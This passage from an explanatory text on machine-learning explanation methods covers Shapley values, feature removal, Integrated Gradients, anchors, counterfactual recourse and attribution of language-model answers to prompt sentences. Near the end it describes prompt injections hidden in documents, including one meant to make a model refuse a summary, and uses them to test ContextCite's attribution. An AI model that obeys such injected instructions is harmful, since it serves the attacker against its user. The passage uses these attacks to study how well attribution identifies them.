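The weight is infinite for the mask that keeps nothing and for the one that keeps everything, so the surrogate must match the baseline score and the original score exactly. On the loan model, leaving out employment, the surrogate is 0.9 + φ₁p + φ₂q, and its coefficients must add up to −0.7. The mask that keeps only the applicant's income scores 0.3, which would require φ₁ = −0.6, and the one that keeps only the debt scores 0.5, which would require φ₂ = −0.4. Those add up to −1.0, which is 0.3 too low. Since the two masks have equal weight, least squares splits the correction equally, which gives −0.45 and −0.25 again. LIME with equal weights had the same coefficients, but its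 surrogate got the applicant's own score wrong because it did not have to match the baseline and original scores exactly.

Nearly full and nearly empty masks count the most in this regression. With 15 features, a mask that keeps one has 1,716 times the weight of a mask that keeps seven. In LIME, the weights fall with distance from the original input, so nearly empty masks count the least.

If the explainer uses every mask, the regression gives the exact Shapley values. With a sample of masks, it gives estimates that vary from run to run, as LIME's do, but they can be more accurate than estimates from sampled orders. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), regression was much more accurate than sampling orders in tests on two decision trees, one that used 10 features and one that used only 3 of 100.

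For some models, Shapley values can be computed without sampling. If a model is a weighted sum of its inputs and the explainer fills in missing features without regard to the ones kept, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]). For collections of decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm computes exact values in time proportional to T·L·D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves and D the depth. TreeSHAP needs access to the trees themselves, so someone who can only submit inputs to the model cannot use it.

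### Two ways to remove a feature

The loan calculation filled in every missing input with one approved applicant's value. More often, the explainer averages over a population and must choose which people to include.

Suppose another lender's score is 0.2 + 0.6a, where a = 1 means adequate income. The lender also records t, which is 1 for anyone who pays income tax, and in this population t always equals a. The model does not use t. Half of all applicants have a = 1, so the average score is 0.5. An applicant with a = 0 and t = 0 scores 0.2 and wants to know what accounts for the difference of −0.3 from the average.

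With *interventional* removal, the explainer keeps the features in S at the applicant's values and draws the others from the whole population, regardless of S:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

With *conditional* (or observational) removal, the explainer averages only over people who share the applicant's values for S:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

| Features kept | Interventional average | Conditional average |
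|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Tax | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Shapley value of income** | **−0.3** | **−0.15** |
| **Shapley value of tax** | **0** | **−0.15** |

The methods differ in the third row. Changing the tax entry doesn't affect the score, so the interventional average stays at 0.5. But anyone who learns that the applicant pays no income tax can infer that the income is inadequate and the score is 0.2.

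Whether to use interventional or conditional removal depends on the question, and researchers have debated the choice at length. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional removal for almost every purpose, arguing that conditional removal confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland favor conditional removal for risk management. They object that interventional removal runs the model on combinations of values that never occur, such as an applicant with an adequate income who pays no tax.

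Researchers disagree most sharply about features that a lender has deliberately excluded, such as race. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) warns that conditional removal can give such a feature a large value, leading an auditor to conclude wrongly that the model is sensitive to it. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes the same behaviour as useful, because a model can depend on an excluded feature through correlated features, such as address. Both points are sound, because a non-zero conditional value for race shows that the scores carry information about race, but not whether editing the race entry would change them.

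Chen and colleagues, who include both of SHAP's creators, argue that the choice of removal should depend on the goal, with interventional removal for explanations that are "true to the model" and conditional removal for those that are "true to the data". They tested one case of each. For the first, they trained a model of loan default on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and simulated applicants changing their features to the population average, starting with the feature that had the largest Shapley value. Predicted risk fell far more when features were ranked by interventional values than by conditional ones. This result was close to guaranteed, though, because the model was a weighted sum, and its interventional values are exactly the changes in output from setting each feature to its average.

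For the second, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they also gave credit to genes that the model had dropped. But interventional values also recovered more of the 40 when the model was one that spreads its weights over correlated genes, so a biologist may do as well by changing the model as by changing the method of removal.

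Conditional removal is also much harder to carry out, because the explainer needs to know how the features depend on one another for every subset, and the model does not provide this. Sundararajan and Najmi show that a simple shortcut, averaging over the people in the training data who match the applicant on the kept features, can fail badly. If all of an applicant's values are unique in the data, keeping any single feature leaves only that applicant to average over. Whichever feature comes first in an order then gets the entire difference, and all features end up with equal Shapley values, whatever the model does. They tried the shortcut on a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. Seven of the model's ten features had no effect on its output but still received non-zero Shapley values, and adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made the values of all ten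 identical. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) compares more careful ways of estimating the averages, and describes the debate over when to use each kind of removal as ongoing.

SHAP methods can use either conditional or interventional expectations. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by conditional expectations, but KernelSHAP fills in values for missing features as though the features were independent. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that KernelSHAP therefore estimates the interventional quantity. TreeSHAP has both a conditional and an interventional version.

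### Gradients along a path

For a model with smooth inputs, there is a relative of the Shapley value that uses gradients. *Integrated Gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, moves all the features together in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

In the loan model, the slope for income is 0.3 + 0.3b, which falls from 0.6 at the reference case to 0.3 at the refused application and averages 0.45 along the line between them. The slope for debt falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and averages 0.25. Both features fall from 1 to 0, so the attributions are −0.45 and −0.25. The average includes the effect of the bonus, which the single gradient at the refused application misses because the bonus affects the slopes everywhere on the line except there. The attributions always add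 up to f(x) − f(x′), because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change in f. In practice, the explainer approximates the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 points.

Integrated Gradients can still disagree with the Shapley value. If the lender changes the bonus from 0.3ab to 0.3ab², every score in the table stays the same for applicants whose features are 0 or 1, and so do the Shapley values. But Integrated Gradients now gives −0.4 for income and −0.3 for debt, because it also depends on the scores at feature values between 0 and 1. Shapley values average over routes that change one feature completely before starting on the next, whereas Integrated Gradients changes all the features together.

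The explainer needs gradients from inside the model, or extra queries to estimate them. The method does not work for decision trees, because their output changes in jumps. As with Shapley values, the result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, for example, a black pixel gets an attribution of exactly zero, even if the classifier is responding to its blackness.

*SmoothGrad* also averages gradients, but over noisy copies of the original input instead of a path from a baseline:

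SGᵢ = E[ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + ε) ], with ε drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

SmoothGrad is meant to remove the speckle from maps of an image classifier's gradient, which can change abruptly after a tiny change to the picture. The average is the gradient of a blurred version of the model, and σ sets the amount of blur. This isn't true of versions that average the sizes of the gradients and ignore their signs. SmoothGrad is not complete. On the refused application, the noise in debt averages out and leaves the slopes at 0.3 and 0.1, the same as without noise, so the bonus is missing again.

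### Does uniqueness justify the numbers?

People often defend Shapley values by citing Shapley's theorem, which shows that no other rule meets all four conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi reply that the theorem takes a value function as given. There are several reasonable ways to construct that function from the model, and they give different results, so the theorem can't show that any particular set of numbers is the right explanation. The conditions also lose their natural meaning when applied to the value function. In the tax example, the model doesn't use t, but the conditional value function depends on it, so t can receive a value of −0.15 without violating the dummy condition.

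Chen and colleagues accept that the results differ but argue that this is not a flaw, because each choice suits a different question. Sundararajan and Najmi would also keep Shapley values. They favour a single explicit baseline, as in the loan calculation, and prove a uniqueness theorem about the model itself for that method, though the explainer still has to choose the baseline. Their objection applies strongly to a lender who publishes "SHAP values" without further details, but only weakly to one who states what replaced the missing features.

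Kumar and colleagues go further and argue that both ways of removing a feature are bad. Their case against conditional removal relies on a duplicated feature. In a population where nearly everyone has adequate income and low debt, and most of those who lack one have the other, conditional removal gives practically the same values as the loan calculation, −0.45 for income and −0.25 for debt. If the lender's files record debt twice, learning either entry reveals the other, so the entries share credit, and the values become −0.4 for income and −0.15 for each debt entry. Debt's total has grown from −0.25 to −0.3 and income's value has shrunk by the same amount, although no applicant's score has changed. An audit for discrimination could get a different result just because the file also contains a perfect proxy for a sensitive feature.

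*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) proposes to fix this by averaging only over orders that agree with what the explainer knows about causes. If the copy always comes after the original, it adds nothing and gets a score of zero. Kumar and colleagues answer that the explanation then depends on how much the explainer knows, or claims to know, about causes.

Interventional removal avoids giving credit to an entry that the model doesn't read, but like permutation importance it requires queries about impossible people. Kumar and colleagues consider a model trained on two features and their product. Replacing the product while keeping the two features creates inputs in which the product is wrong, and the model's answers to them are little evidence of how it treats real cases. Chen and colleagues would still use interventional removal to explain a particular model, because those answers are facts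 about that model. Their argument is good for the loan formula but weaker for a trained network, where an arbitrary answer to an impossible query can alter the explanation of an ordinary decision.

### Additivity and advice

Kumar and colleagues have another objection, which would apply even if all features were independent. They see no good reason to impose linearity, which Shapley needed to make his rule unique, on a model that does more than add up its inputs. Their example is a model that multiplies its features, each of which averages zero. If even one feature is missing, the expected output is zero, so each of the d features gets f(x)/d. With two features at 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5, although one is a hundred times larger.

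Lundberg and Lee's theorem addresses part of this, because it yields the Shapley value without assuming linearity. It instead assumes *consistency*, which means that if a model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same for every subset, the feature's attribution must not fall. Consistency is easier to accept than linearity as a requirement for explanations. The result for the product is still no more informative, but equal shares are defensible there because neither factor alone would have moved the output from its average. Showing how the two factors work together requires a score for the pair, and such interaction scores come up again with long prompts.

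The objection about advice is harder to answer. Kumar and colleagues take the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)² and a person with x = 1, in a population where x averages 0 with variance 1. The person's score of 2 is the highest possible and the average score is 0, so the Shapley value of x is +2. Someone who read this as advice to increase x would lower their score. On the loan model, the −0.45 for income can mislead in the same way as LIME's coefficient, since adequate income alone would have raised the applicant's score by only 0.3 and the lender would still have refused the loan. The LendingClub experiment does not resolve this problem, because it used a weighted sum, in which each feature's effect is the same whatever the others are. Kumar and colleagues also cite interviews and a survey in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output and still used it to judge whether a model was ready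 for deployment.

### Irrelevant features that receive weight

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, reject Shapley values altogether. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the current decision. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. They argue that an irrelevant feature is unimportant for the decision, but that Shapley values sometimes rank an irrelevant feature above relevant ones. They conclude that Shapley values mislead people about importance.

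They prove the second premise with a small decision tree that has four inputs, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 when the first input is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. The decision being explained is its output of 0 when all four inputs are 0. If the last three inputs stay at 0, the output is 0 whatever the first input is. Changing any one of those three to 1 changes the output to 1, so they are relevant and the first is not. But the Shapley values, calculated with all 16 input combinations equally likely, are +0.172 for the first input and −0.120 for each of the others.

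They then checked every function of four such inputs, apart from the two constant ones. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for some decision, and in 1.9%, an irrelevant feature outranked all the others. These percentages count a function if even one of its 16 decisions shows the problem. The first problem affects at most about one in ten individual decisions, and the second about one in 600. Most of these functions are also unlike any model that someone would train, so the percentages don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. But larger models can have it too, since *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such functions exist for any number of inputs.

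The example is correct, so a defender of Shapley values has to dispute the first premise. The tree's first input is irrelevant only to this one decision. If the second input were 1 and the rest 0, changing the first would reverse the output, so it is not a dummy under Shapley's condition. It gets a large value because learning that it is 0 doubles the average output, from 3/16 to 3/8. A Shapley value measures how far a feature moved the score from its average, while relevance concerns what was enough to guarantee the decision. Marques-Silva and Huang can fairly answer that the method's promoters blurred this difference. They quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who promised in an early paper that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" would get zero. A reader trying to understand a single refusal would take "the prediction" to mean that refusal.

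## What would have changed the decision, and what was enough for it

The Shapley values of −0.45 for income and −0.25 for debt don't show whether the refused applicant would have to change both to get the loan. Suppose a rival lender uses the score 0.2 + 0.45a + 0.25b, with the same threshold of 0.6. The refused applicant and the reference case still score 0.2 and 0.9, and the Shapley values are the same. But an adequate income alone would raise the applicant's score to 0.65 at the rival lender, enough for the loan, and to only 0.5 at the original lender. The counterfactuals would therefore differ between the two lenders, as would the sufficient conditions for the refusal.

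### The nearest input with a different decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as explanations that a company could give without describing how its model works. In their example, a lender refuses someone who earns £30,000 and would have made the loan at £45,000. They look for the smallest such change by choosing the altered input x′ that minimizes

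λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the score the applicant wants and d measures the distance from the original input x. The search finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and searches again, until f(x′) is close enough to y′. Their suggested distance is

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how much it varies in the data. A change therefore counts for less in a feature that varies a lot. Adding absolute differences instead of squares also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

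The distance can determine which counterfactual the applicant receives. Suppose income and low debt in the loan formula can take any value from 0 to 1. The refused applicant could reach 0.6 by raising income to 1 and low debt to 0.25, or by raising income to 0.5 and low debt to 1. If both features have a MAD of 1, the distances are 1.25 and 1.5, so the first route is shorter. If income instead has a MAD of 0.5, the distances are 2.25 and 2, so the second route is shorter.

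Wachter and colleagues saw larger effects in a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With an ordinary squared distance, one counterfactual gave a student a grade average of −1.6. With the MAD distance, the grade averages stayed the same and the exam scores changed, as did race for the Black students.

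A counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the model's treatment of that student depends on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that doesn't change race is not evidence that the treatment is independent of race, because it describes only some of the facts the decision depends on. The same network produced counterfactuals for white students that didn't change race.

### Searching with queries alone

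Wachter and colleagues used a gradient-based optimizer. Someone who can only query the model can estimate a gradient by slightly changing each feature and running the model again, but this takes at least one extra query per feature at every step. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (2019) calls this the bottleneck in that setting and removes it by steering the search towards typical members of the other class.

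*Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2017) introduces Growing Spheres, a method that needs only the model's decisions, not its gradients, scores or training data. It draws random inputs from a small ball around the original. If the model decides any of them differently, the program halves the radius and tries again to look for a nearer one. Once it finds none in the ball, it searches outwards in successive shells until it finds one. It then undoes the changes to that input one at a time, smallest first, and stops before the decision reverts.

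Laugel and colleagues tried this on a model that used 58 features to predict whether a news article would be widely shared, making 10,000 queries for each shell. For one article that the model predicted would be unpopular, only two changes remained at the end: 2,016 more shares for the least-shared article it referred to, and an increase of 913 in a measure of its keywords' popularity.

On the loan model, whose inputs are 0 or 1, a search that widens in the same way finds no counterfactual by changing one input and finds one by changing two, income and debt. A single query can confirm that a counterfactual works, but confirming that it is the nearest is much harder on a large model, because a nearer one may lie between the inputs that the explainer tried.

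### What was enough for the refusal

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, wanted explanations whose range of application was clear. An *anchor* is a sufficient condition in the form of a rule that fits the case being explained. Let D be the distribution from which the explainer draws altered inputs z, and let D(z | A) be the same distribution restricted to inputs that fit rule A. Then

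precision(A) = the probability that f(z) = f(x), with z drawn from D(z | A)

coverage(A) = the probability that z fits A, with z drawn from D

A rule is an anchor if its precision is at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. Among anchors, they prefer the one with the highest coverage. If all eight possible loan applications are equally likely, the refusal gives these figures:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
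|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.75 | 1 |
| Long employment | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Inadequate income | 1 | 0.5 |
| High debt | 1 | 0.5 |
| Inadequate income and high debt | 1 | 0.25 |

The applicant's low income is enough to guarantee a refusal, and so is their high debt. Reporting only one of these may give the impression that the other didn't matter.

Precision also depends on D. If a lender refused 96% of the applications in D, the rule with no conditions would have a precision of 0.96, so it would count as an anchor for every refusal without explaining any of them.

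On a large model, the program has to estimate precision from queries. It starts with no conditions and tries adding each available one. To compare the resulting rules, it takes the rule with the best results so far and the rival whose precision might still be higher, and repeatedly queries the model on one input that fits each. It stops comparing when the rival's upper confidence bound is no more than a small tolerance above the leader's lower bound. It then makes more queries for the chosen rule until the rule's lower bound is above τ or its upper bound is below τ. In the first case the rule is an anchor, and in the second the program adds another condition. The full version keeps ten candidate rules in each round so that one bad early choice doesn't ruin the result.

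If a rule always preserves the decision, a single test can reject a precision below 0.95 at the 5% level after 59 queries, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.049. The program needs more queries because it checks its bounds repeatedly, and it can need far more for a rule whose precision is very close to 0.95.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether 26 students familiar with machine learning could predict a model's decisions on new cases, with the option to answer "I don't know". After one explanation of a model that predicted whether people had high incomes, students shown an anchor were right in 100% of the predictions they made, compared with 68.3% for those shown a LIME explanation, but they made predictions for only 43.1% of the cases, compared with 89.2%. After a second explanation on the same data, students were right in 87.4% of their predictions with anchors and 89.9% with LIME. The clearest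 benefit of an anchor in this study was that people knew when it didn't apply.

Anchors are less helpful for close decisions. When the same kind of model gave a man a 0.57 probability of earning over $50,000, the anchor for that prediction needed nine conditions, including his age range, race, occupation and country. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that LIME may be more useful in such cases.

### Breaking every sufficient condition

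To reverse a decision, one has to break every sufficient condition for it, because any that remains guarantees the same decision. This is why the refused applicant has to change both income and debt. At the rival lender, inadequate income is the only minimal sufficient condition for refusal, so changing income is enough.

In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved the general relation between sufficient conditions for a decision and sets of features that can reverse it if they change. The sufficient conditions must hold without exception, and neither they nor the sets may contain unnecessary features. Each set that can reverse the decision is then a *minimal hitting set* of the sufficient conditions, which means that it contains at least one feature from every condition and would miss a condition if any feature were removed.

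Conversely, if a set of features includes at least one feature from every sufficient condition, some change to the values in that set will reverse the decision. This is because the features outside the set can't contain a whole sufficient condition, so fixing them doesn't guarantee the decision. In the approved reference case, adequate income and low debt form a single sufficient condition, so changing either one can reverse the approval.

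A feature therefore appears in some minimal sufficient condition exactly when it appears in some minimal change, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes. Employment does not appear in any minimal sufficient condition or any minimal change.

The relation is exact only if the sufficient conditions have no exceptions. An anchor with a precision of 0.95 can have exceptions, which are inputs that satisfy the anchor but get a different decision. Such an anchor therefore does not prove that an applicant has to change one of its features to reverse the decision. To rule out exceptions in a large model, Ignatiev and colleagues translate the model into logical formulas instead of querying it, and this translation requires access to the model's internals.

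### Several answers at the same distance

Either an inadequate income or high debt would have led to a refusal for the approved applicant in the reference case. Each counterfactual changes one feature, so neither is nearer, and an explainer who reports only one has chosen between them. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that anchors and counterfactuals are not always unique, whereas SHAP values are. A company with an interest in the decision can therefore choose the explanation that suits it.

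Wachter and colleagues run their search from several random starting points and suggest giving people a varied set of the results. They think this will often help more than the single nearest counterfactual, since the nearest change may be hard to make.

Counterfactuals at the same distance from the original input can also differ in how much they rely on the other values staying the same. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 1 if its third input is 1, or if its first and second inputs are both 1. On the input (1, 0, 0) it outputs 0. Changing the second input to 1 makes the output 1 only if the first stays at 1, while changing the third to 1 makes the output 1 whatever the values of the other two.

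Their *conjunctive counterfactuals* specify which features must change and which must stay the same. Any feature they leave out is free to vary. For the loan applicant, such an explanation would require adequate income and low debt but leave employment free, so an applicant who changed jobs would know that the advice still held. In tests on tree ensembles and neural networks, these explanations generally required no more changes than those from popular methods that return a single altered input, but generating them requires access to the model's internals.

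### Changes on paper and changes in life

Advice that an applicant can use to get a better decision is called *recourse*. Not every counterfactual provides it, because nobody can act on advice to change race or become younger. The usual solution is to restrict the search, for example by fixing race and allowing age only to increase. This makes the advice more practical but removes the evidence of discrimination that Wachter and colleagues found in the grade network. An auditor should therefore search without these restrictions, even if the advice in the applicant's letter comes from a restricted search.

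Some features can't be changed without changing others. Suppose a lender requires adequate income, low debt and a long time in the current job, and refuses an applicant who lacks only the income. The nearest counterfactual changes only income. But if the applicant gets a better salary by taking a new job, they no longer meet the employment requirement, and the lender refuses them again.

Wachter and colleagues knowingly treat the features as independent. They argue that this suits a person checking a file for mistakes, since correcting a wrong income entry doesn't change anything else, and that accurate causal models are difficult to build and explain. This defends the assumption well when the aim is to contest a decision, but only weakly when the aim is to give advice. An alternative, which Karimi and colleagues call *consequential recommendations*, is to search over actions, such as taking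 a new job, and use a causal model to predict how each would change the features. This causal model describes the applicant's life, so querying the lender's model can't supply it.

An applicant can also change the application without changing the situation it is supposed to describe. For example, they might move a debt into a relative's name but keep repaying it themselves. The score would rise, although the applicant would be no better able to repay the loan.

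### Recourse against robustness

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for some models, no attribution method can give nearly identical applicants nearly identical explanations and also always give people useful advice.

They treat an attribution φ(x) as a direction in which to move the input. Let δ be the greatest distance that a person can move, and let T(x) be the set of permitted inputs within that distance that would satisfy the person. A method is *recourse sensitive* if, whenever T(x) is not empty,

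φ(x) = α(y − x) for some α > 0 and some y in T(x).

This is a lenient requirement, because the attribution can have any length and can point to any input that works. A method is *robust* if φ is continuous, so that a small enough change in x changes the explanation only slightly. The theorem assumes the following:

- The distance δ is greater than zero, and the person may change all the features, at most k of them, or only move in certain directions.
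- The person's satisfaction depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change.
- There is some output that doesn't satisfy the person as it stands, but that the person would be satisfied to exchange for another.
- The input space contains a straight line segment longer than δ, and the person may move between any two of its points that are within reach.

Under these assumptions, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust.

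One of the paper's examples, an automatic check of profile pictures, shows why. The check rejects a picture if the person and the background are too similar in brightness. Let x be the brightness of the background minus that of the person. Suppose the check accepts a picture when x² is at least 1, and the user can change x by at most 1.5. At x = −0.7, only a darker background will work, because the lightest one within reach gives x = 0.8. The attribution must therefore be negative. At x = 0.7, only a lighter background will work, so the attribution must be positive. A continuous attribution has to pass through zero between these points. An attribution of zero gives the user no direction, even though every user in that range could get the picture accepted.

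Fokkema and colleagues ran several methods on two rejected pictures. For one picture, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and LIME's automatic version gave zero for every pixel, SHAP gave a barely visible negative value, and another version of LIME gave all pixels the same large value. None of the results pointed to a change that would help.

Counterfactuals always satisfy the recourse requirement, so they lose robustness. A user at x = 0.01 would receive advice to lighten the background and one at −0.01 to darken it. Both users can get their pictures accepted by following the advice, though the difference may look arbitrary. Fokkema and colleagues also put recourse first when it conflicts with robustness. They suggest giving people a set of possible directions, which would let both users see both options.

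The theorem shows only that problematic models exist, and some models avoid the conflict. If the accepted inputs form a convex set, the nearest one is always unique and moves smoothly as x changes. The loan formula has this property when income and debt can take any value from 0 to 1, despite its bonus for having both. But Fokkema and colleagues expect most non-trivial models to have regions like the one in the picture example, where people on opposite sides need to move in opposite directions.

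### Advice that expires

An applicant may need a year to follow the advice, and the lender may retrain its model in the meantime. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives the example of someone who saves the recommended amount and is still refused because the lender has slightly retrained its model.

The nearest counterfactual is especially vulnerable to a model update because it only just meets the threshold. Suppose the refused applicant raises income to 1 and low debt to 0.25, for a score of exactly 0.6. If retraining cuts the bonus from 0.3 to 0.25, the score falls to 0.5875 and the lender refuses again. An applicant who had raised low debt to 1 would still score 0.85 and get the loan. A counterfactual is *valid* if it reverses the decision. *Robust* counterfactual methods, in this second sense of the word, are designed to give advice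 that stays valid after the model changes, which is the focus of *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026). One way to achieve this is to aim for a wider margin, as in the loan example, but the applicant then has to do more.

The size of a safe margin depends on how the model will change. Some methods allow for small changes to the model's parameters, while others compare several retrained models. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) tests methods against the same eight families of model change, using four datasets and five neural networks for each dataset. It counts only counterfactuals that worked on the original model. It also reports how many people received one and how much they would have to change, because a method could otherwise look robust by giving advice only in easy cases or by recommending enormous changes. The paper puts little weight on guarantees that cover only bounded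 changes to the parameters.

Robust methods usually account for only one limited update, but a lender may retrain every month as its applicants and the economy change. In the experiments in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026), both standard and robust counterfactuals systematically lost validity when the model kept updating on new data. The paper proposes repairing old advice after each update, which preserved validity in its experiments and took less computation than generating new advice each time. The repair helps only if the lender stays in contact with the people it refused.

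Advice can also fail because other people follow it. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) considers applicants who compete for a limited number of places. In its example, the threshold is a score of 0.51, and rejected candidates receive advice on how to reach it. Several reach it, but a stronger candidate also applies, and one of those who followed the advice is rejected again. The paper describes a program trained to anticipate such effects and give advice that stays valid for a chosen period.

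People who follow the advice may also end up in the data for the next model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) calls advice *performatively valid* if the updated model still accepts everyone for whom the advice worked on the original model, however much of the new data comes from people who followed it. Advice to move a debt into a relative's name could easily fail this test. If many applicants did so and defaulted as often as before, a model trained on their records would learn to give less weight to low debt, and the lender might refuse the next person who tried it. Records of applicants who had actually paid off their debts and become better able to repay a loan would not cause this change.

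## Tracing a language model's answer to parts of its prompt

The explanations so far concerned a score or a yes-or-no decision, but a language model returns text. People often put documents in a model's prompt and ask a question about them. One question in HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that take more than one document to answer, is which artist has worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. Given a set of short articles, Meta's Llama 3 8B named Steven Wilson and his album *Grace for Drowning*. One article gives the album's release date, and another mentions Wilson's work with King Crimson. An explainer can remove some sentences and run the model again to find out which ones the answer depended on, but first has to decide what to measure.

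### Turning an answer into a number

A language model assigns probabilities to *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that it could write next. The probability of a whole answer R, given the documents C and the question Q, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(R | C, Q) = p(r₁ | C, Q) · p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) · p(r₃ | C, Q, r₁, r₂) · …

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 make an answer with a probability of 0.36. The explainer changes the documents and computes the probability of the original answer again. This takes one pass through the model, and the random choice of words doesn't affect the result because the model writes nothing new. To explain a single sentence of a long answer, the explainer uses only the probabilities of that sentence's tokens, given the documents and everything the model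 wrote before it.

This number depends on the answer's exact wording. If removing a document makes the model more likely to write "Wilson" than "Steven Wilson", the probability of the original answer falls even though the meaning is the same.

Some providers return text without probabilities. The explainer can instead have the model write a new answer for each altered prompt and measure how similar it is to the original answer, for example by comparing *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) mentions this option, although its experiments use probabilities. This method takes more computation because the model has to write each answer in full. Chance also affects the results, and a similarity measure may give a high score to two answers that differ only by the word "not".

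### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapt LIME to this problem. Their method works as follows:

1. The explainer divides the documents into *sources*, usually sentences.
2. The explainer draws a random mask that keeps each source with probability one half, and deletes the others.
3. The explainer runs the model on what is left and records the probability p of the original answer.
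4. The explainer converts p to its logit, log(p / (1 − p)).
5. After repeating this with other masks, the explainer fits a linear model to the logits using the lasso. The coefficients are the sources' scores.

The linear model predicts the logit of the probability because a linear model's output can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The logit converts probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 to 0, 2.2 and 4.6. All masks have equal weight, so a sentence's score is its average effect over prompts with about half their sentences missing.

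The four highest-scoring sentences for the King Crimson answer came from the articles about Wilson and his album, and their scores ranged from 1.46 to 1.82. In the fitted model, keeping a sentence with a score of 1.82 multiplies the odds of the answer by about six.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that 32 masks were enough in their experiments, including one on a 98-sentence article about Antarctica. Ordinary regression would need at least as many masks as sentences. The lasso needs fewer because the number required grows roughly as k·log d, where d is the number of sources and k is the number that matter. To check that k is usually small, they removed sentences one at a time and counted those whose removal changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more. Often only a handful did, even in long articles. They estimated that an explanation takes 32 times as much computation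 as the original answer. The runs can all happen at once, and the same 32 can be used to explain every sentence in the answer.

They also tested whether the scores predict the effects of masks that the fit had not used. For each new mask, they added up the scores of the sources it kept, then computed the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities. They report high correlations for Llama 3 8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini on questions about Wikipedia articles, HotpotQA questions and news summaries, with up to 1,000 examples of each. The correlation was lower when the sources were single words. They suggest this is because an answer may depend on many words at once, and words depend on one another more than sentences do. A rank correlation tests only whether the scores put the masks in the right order, so it is weaker evidence about the size of each effect. Users can repeat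 this check on their own prompts by holding back a few masks.

*Prompt injections*, instructions that an attacker hides in a document so that the model will follow them, provide a test in which the cause of the answer is known. The injected text had the highest score in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama 3 8B, and in 90% and 85% of cases in two sets of about 20 examples each on Phi-3-mini. In one of the misses, the attack was meant to make the model refuse to summarize an article about Tupper Lake in New York, but a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire had the highest score. The model refused even without the injected text, so the score was probably right about the cause.

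Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the ones that remain. If a text introduces John and then Charlie, and the next sentence begins with "He", deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. (Damaged prompts of this kind are off-distribution inputs, which a later section covers.)

### Removing one source at a time

A simpler method applies occlusion to the prompt, removing one source at a time. The *leave-one-out* score of source sᵢ is

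log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without sᵢ, Q)

This measures the effect of a source in the prompt that the model actually received, which ContextCite's average does not. But a document of 500 sentences takes 501 passes through the model. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, reduce the cost in four ways:

- They store the model's calculations for the text that comes before the removed source, since its removal doesn't affect them. In theory this saves about half the work. In practice it made the computation 1.6 times faster, with almost no change in the scores.
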